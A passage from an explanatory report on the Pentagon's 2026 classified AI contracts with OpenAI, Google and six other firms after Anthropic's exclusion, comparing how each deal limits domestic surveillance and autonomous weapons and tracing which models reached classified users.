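Google followed in late April with an amendment to its existing contract. The existence of the deal is much better established than its wording. Shah (2026), in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, took the terms from The Information, a technology news site that relied on one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify them. A second source confirmed to Axios that there was an agreement for "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google said in a statement that it supported both classified and unclassified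 government projects (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

Some Google employees objected. Staff protests in 2018 had led the company to leave Project Maven, the drone-video project that led to the Maven Smart System. This time, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Google could argue that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing them carried legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience had shown these risks.

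On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, and Oracle (2026) published its own notice the same day. Anthropic was not among the companies. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," Michael told CNBC, without naming Anthropic.

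The companies were to supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had flagship models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle ran clouds that could host other companies' models. Michael said the department also wanted open-source models, which it had not sought in this way before. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, was developing such models but had not yet publicly released one. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it.

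The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said the companies would deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7). DISA's scale ends at IL6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) said neither level goes above Secret, but this is almost certainly wrong, because IL6 already covers Secret and IL7 would add nothing.

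At the time of the announcement, some of the eight companies had neither a finished contract nor an authorised system. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was "now approved" for these networks, but a Pentagon spokesperson told it that some companies were under contract while others were still finalising the details. The department gave no deployment dates and did not say how much it would pay, if anything.

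### Three versions of the same two limits

Anthropic had sought to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, whether or not the law allowed them. OpenAI and Google both said they shared these red lines, but the language in their contracts is weaker, in different ways.

| | Anthropic's proposed terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
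| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibits mass surveillance | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight |
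| Technical safeguards | No means of enforcing the policy on a closed network | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI's March language on surveillance comes fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. The contract expressly rules out "deliberate tracking", even with commercial data, which would cover an official using bought phone-location records to identify everyone at a protest. It is less clear on a search for a foreign spy's contacts that also sweeps in hundreds of Americans, because the official could say that this was not intentional. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called that word "the get out of jail free card", according to The Intercept (2026).

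OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract included this restriction, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson was not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt was reasonable because the new clauses that OpenAI published do not mention the NSA or any other agency.

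OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to rules the Pentagon already had. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each strike. OpenAI argued that later policy changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stood. But the contract cites the directive by date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a government lawyer could read it to mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

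OpenAI relied more on how it would deploy the model, which would run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but not much of one for a warship with a reliable connection, where a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets and send them to the weapons.

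The stronger protection is OpenAI's stated plan to run its own classifiers, programs that scan prompts and answers for prohibited uses, and to involve security-cleared staff. Anthropic could neither block requests to Claude Gov nor see the prompts. OpenAI therefore claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. That is right about enforcement if the arrangement works as described, but Anthropic's terms put stricter limits on what the military may do, and a lab can enforce only the limits in its contract.

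Google's reported terms are the weakest of the three. "Should not" reads more like a shared expectation than a prohibition, and the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. A research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. Google also reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings on request, giving up the control OpenAI said it had kept. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon got from Google nearly everything it had asked of Anthropic.

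The phrase "appropriate human oversight" would matter most when an officer has only seconds to stop an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to consider an AI weapon's decision, because with less time the operator may simply approve it. Such a law would bind every supplier equally, regardless of any lab's bargaining power. In late April, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI.

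Outsiders still cannot compare all eight agreements. Warren asked in July whether the terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any company language it had refused Anthropic. By September The Intercept had obtained one contract reflecting OpenAI's classified deployment and was waiting for equivalent documents from the other labs.

### Which models had arrived by late 2026

The best evidence of actual use comes from Michael's remarks on 10 September, reported by Vincent. He said troops using Maven had compared ChatGPT and Grok with Claude, which had left the system months earlier. ChatGPT and Grok were therefore in use on a classified system by early September, and probably by the summer. If they were in use by the summer, both reached some classified users before they opened to the general workforce on GenAI.mil on 31 August. That order is surprising given the levels of secrecy,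 but Maven already had an accredited environment and served far fewer people.

Michael did not say whose cloud hosted ChatGPT for Maven's users. This matters for OpenAI's promises because its classifiers protect only the installations where it can run them. If Maven's users got ChatGPT through another company's service, that service's terms may have applied instead.

Gemini was covered by an agreement for classified work and authorised on at least one classified cloud, but there was no comparable official account of anyone using it there. The May announcement is the only public evidence for Reflection's and Nvidia's models. The Pentagon had probably removed all or nearly all of Claude by October, though the NSA may still have been using Mythos.

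Hegseth's larger goal in January was to give three million people access to AI models at every classification level through GenAI.mil. In September the portal was still an unclassified tool, and people on classified networks used ChatGPT and Grok in specialised systems such as Maven.
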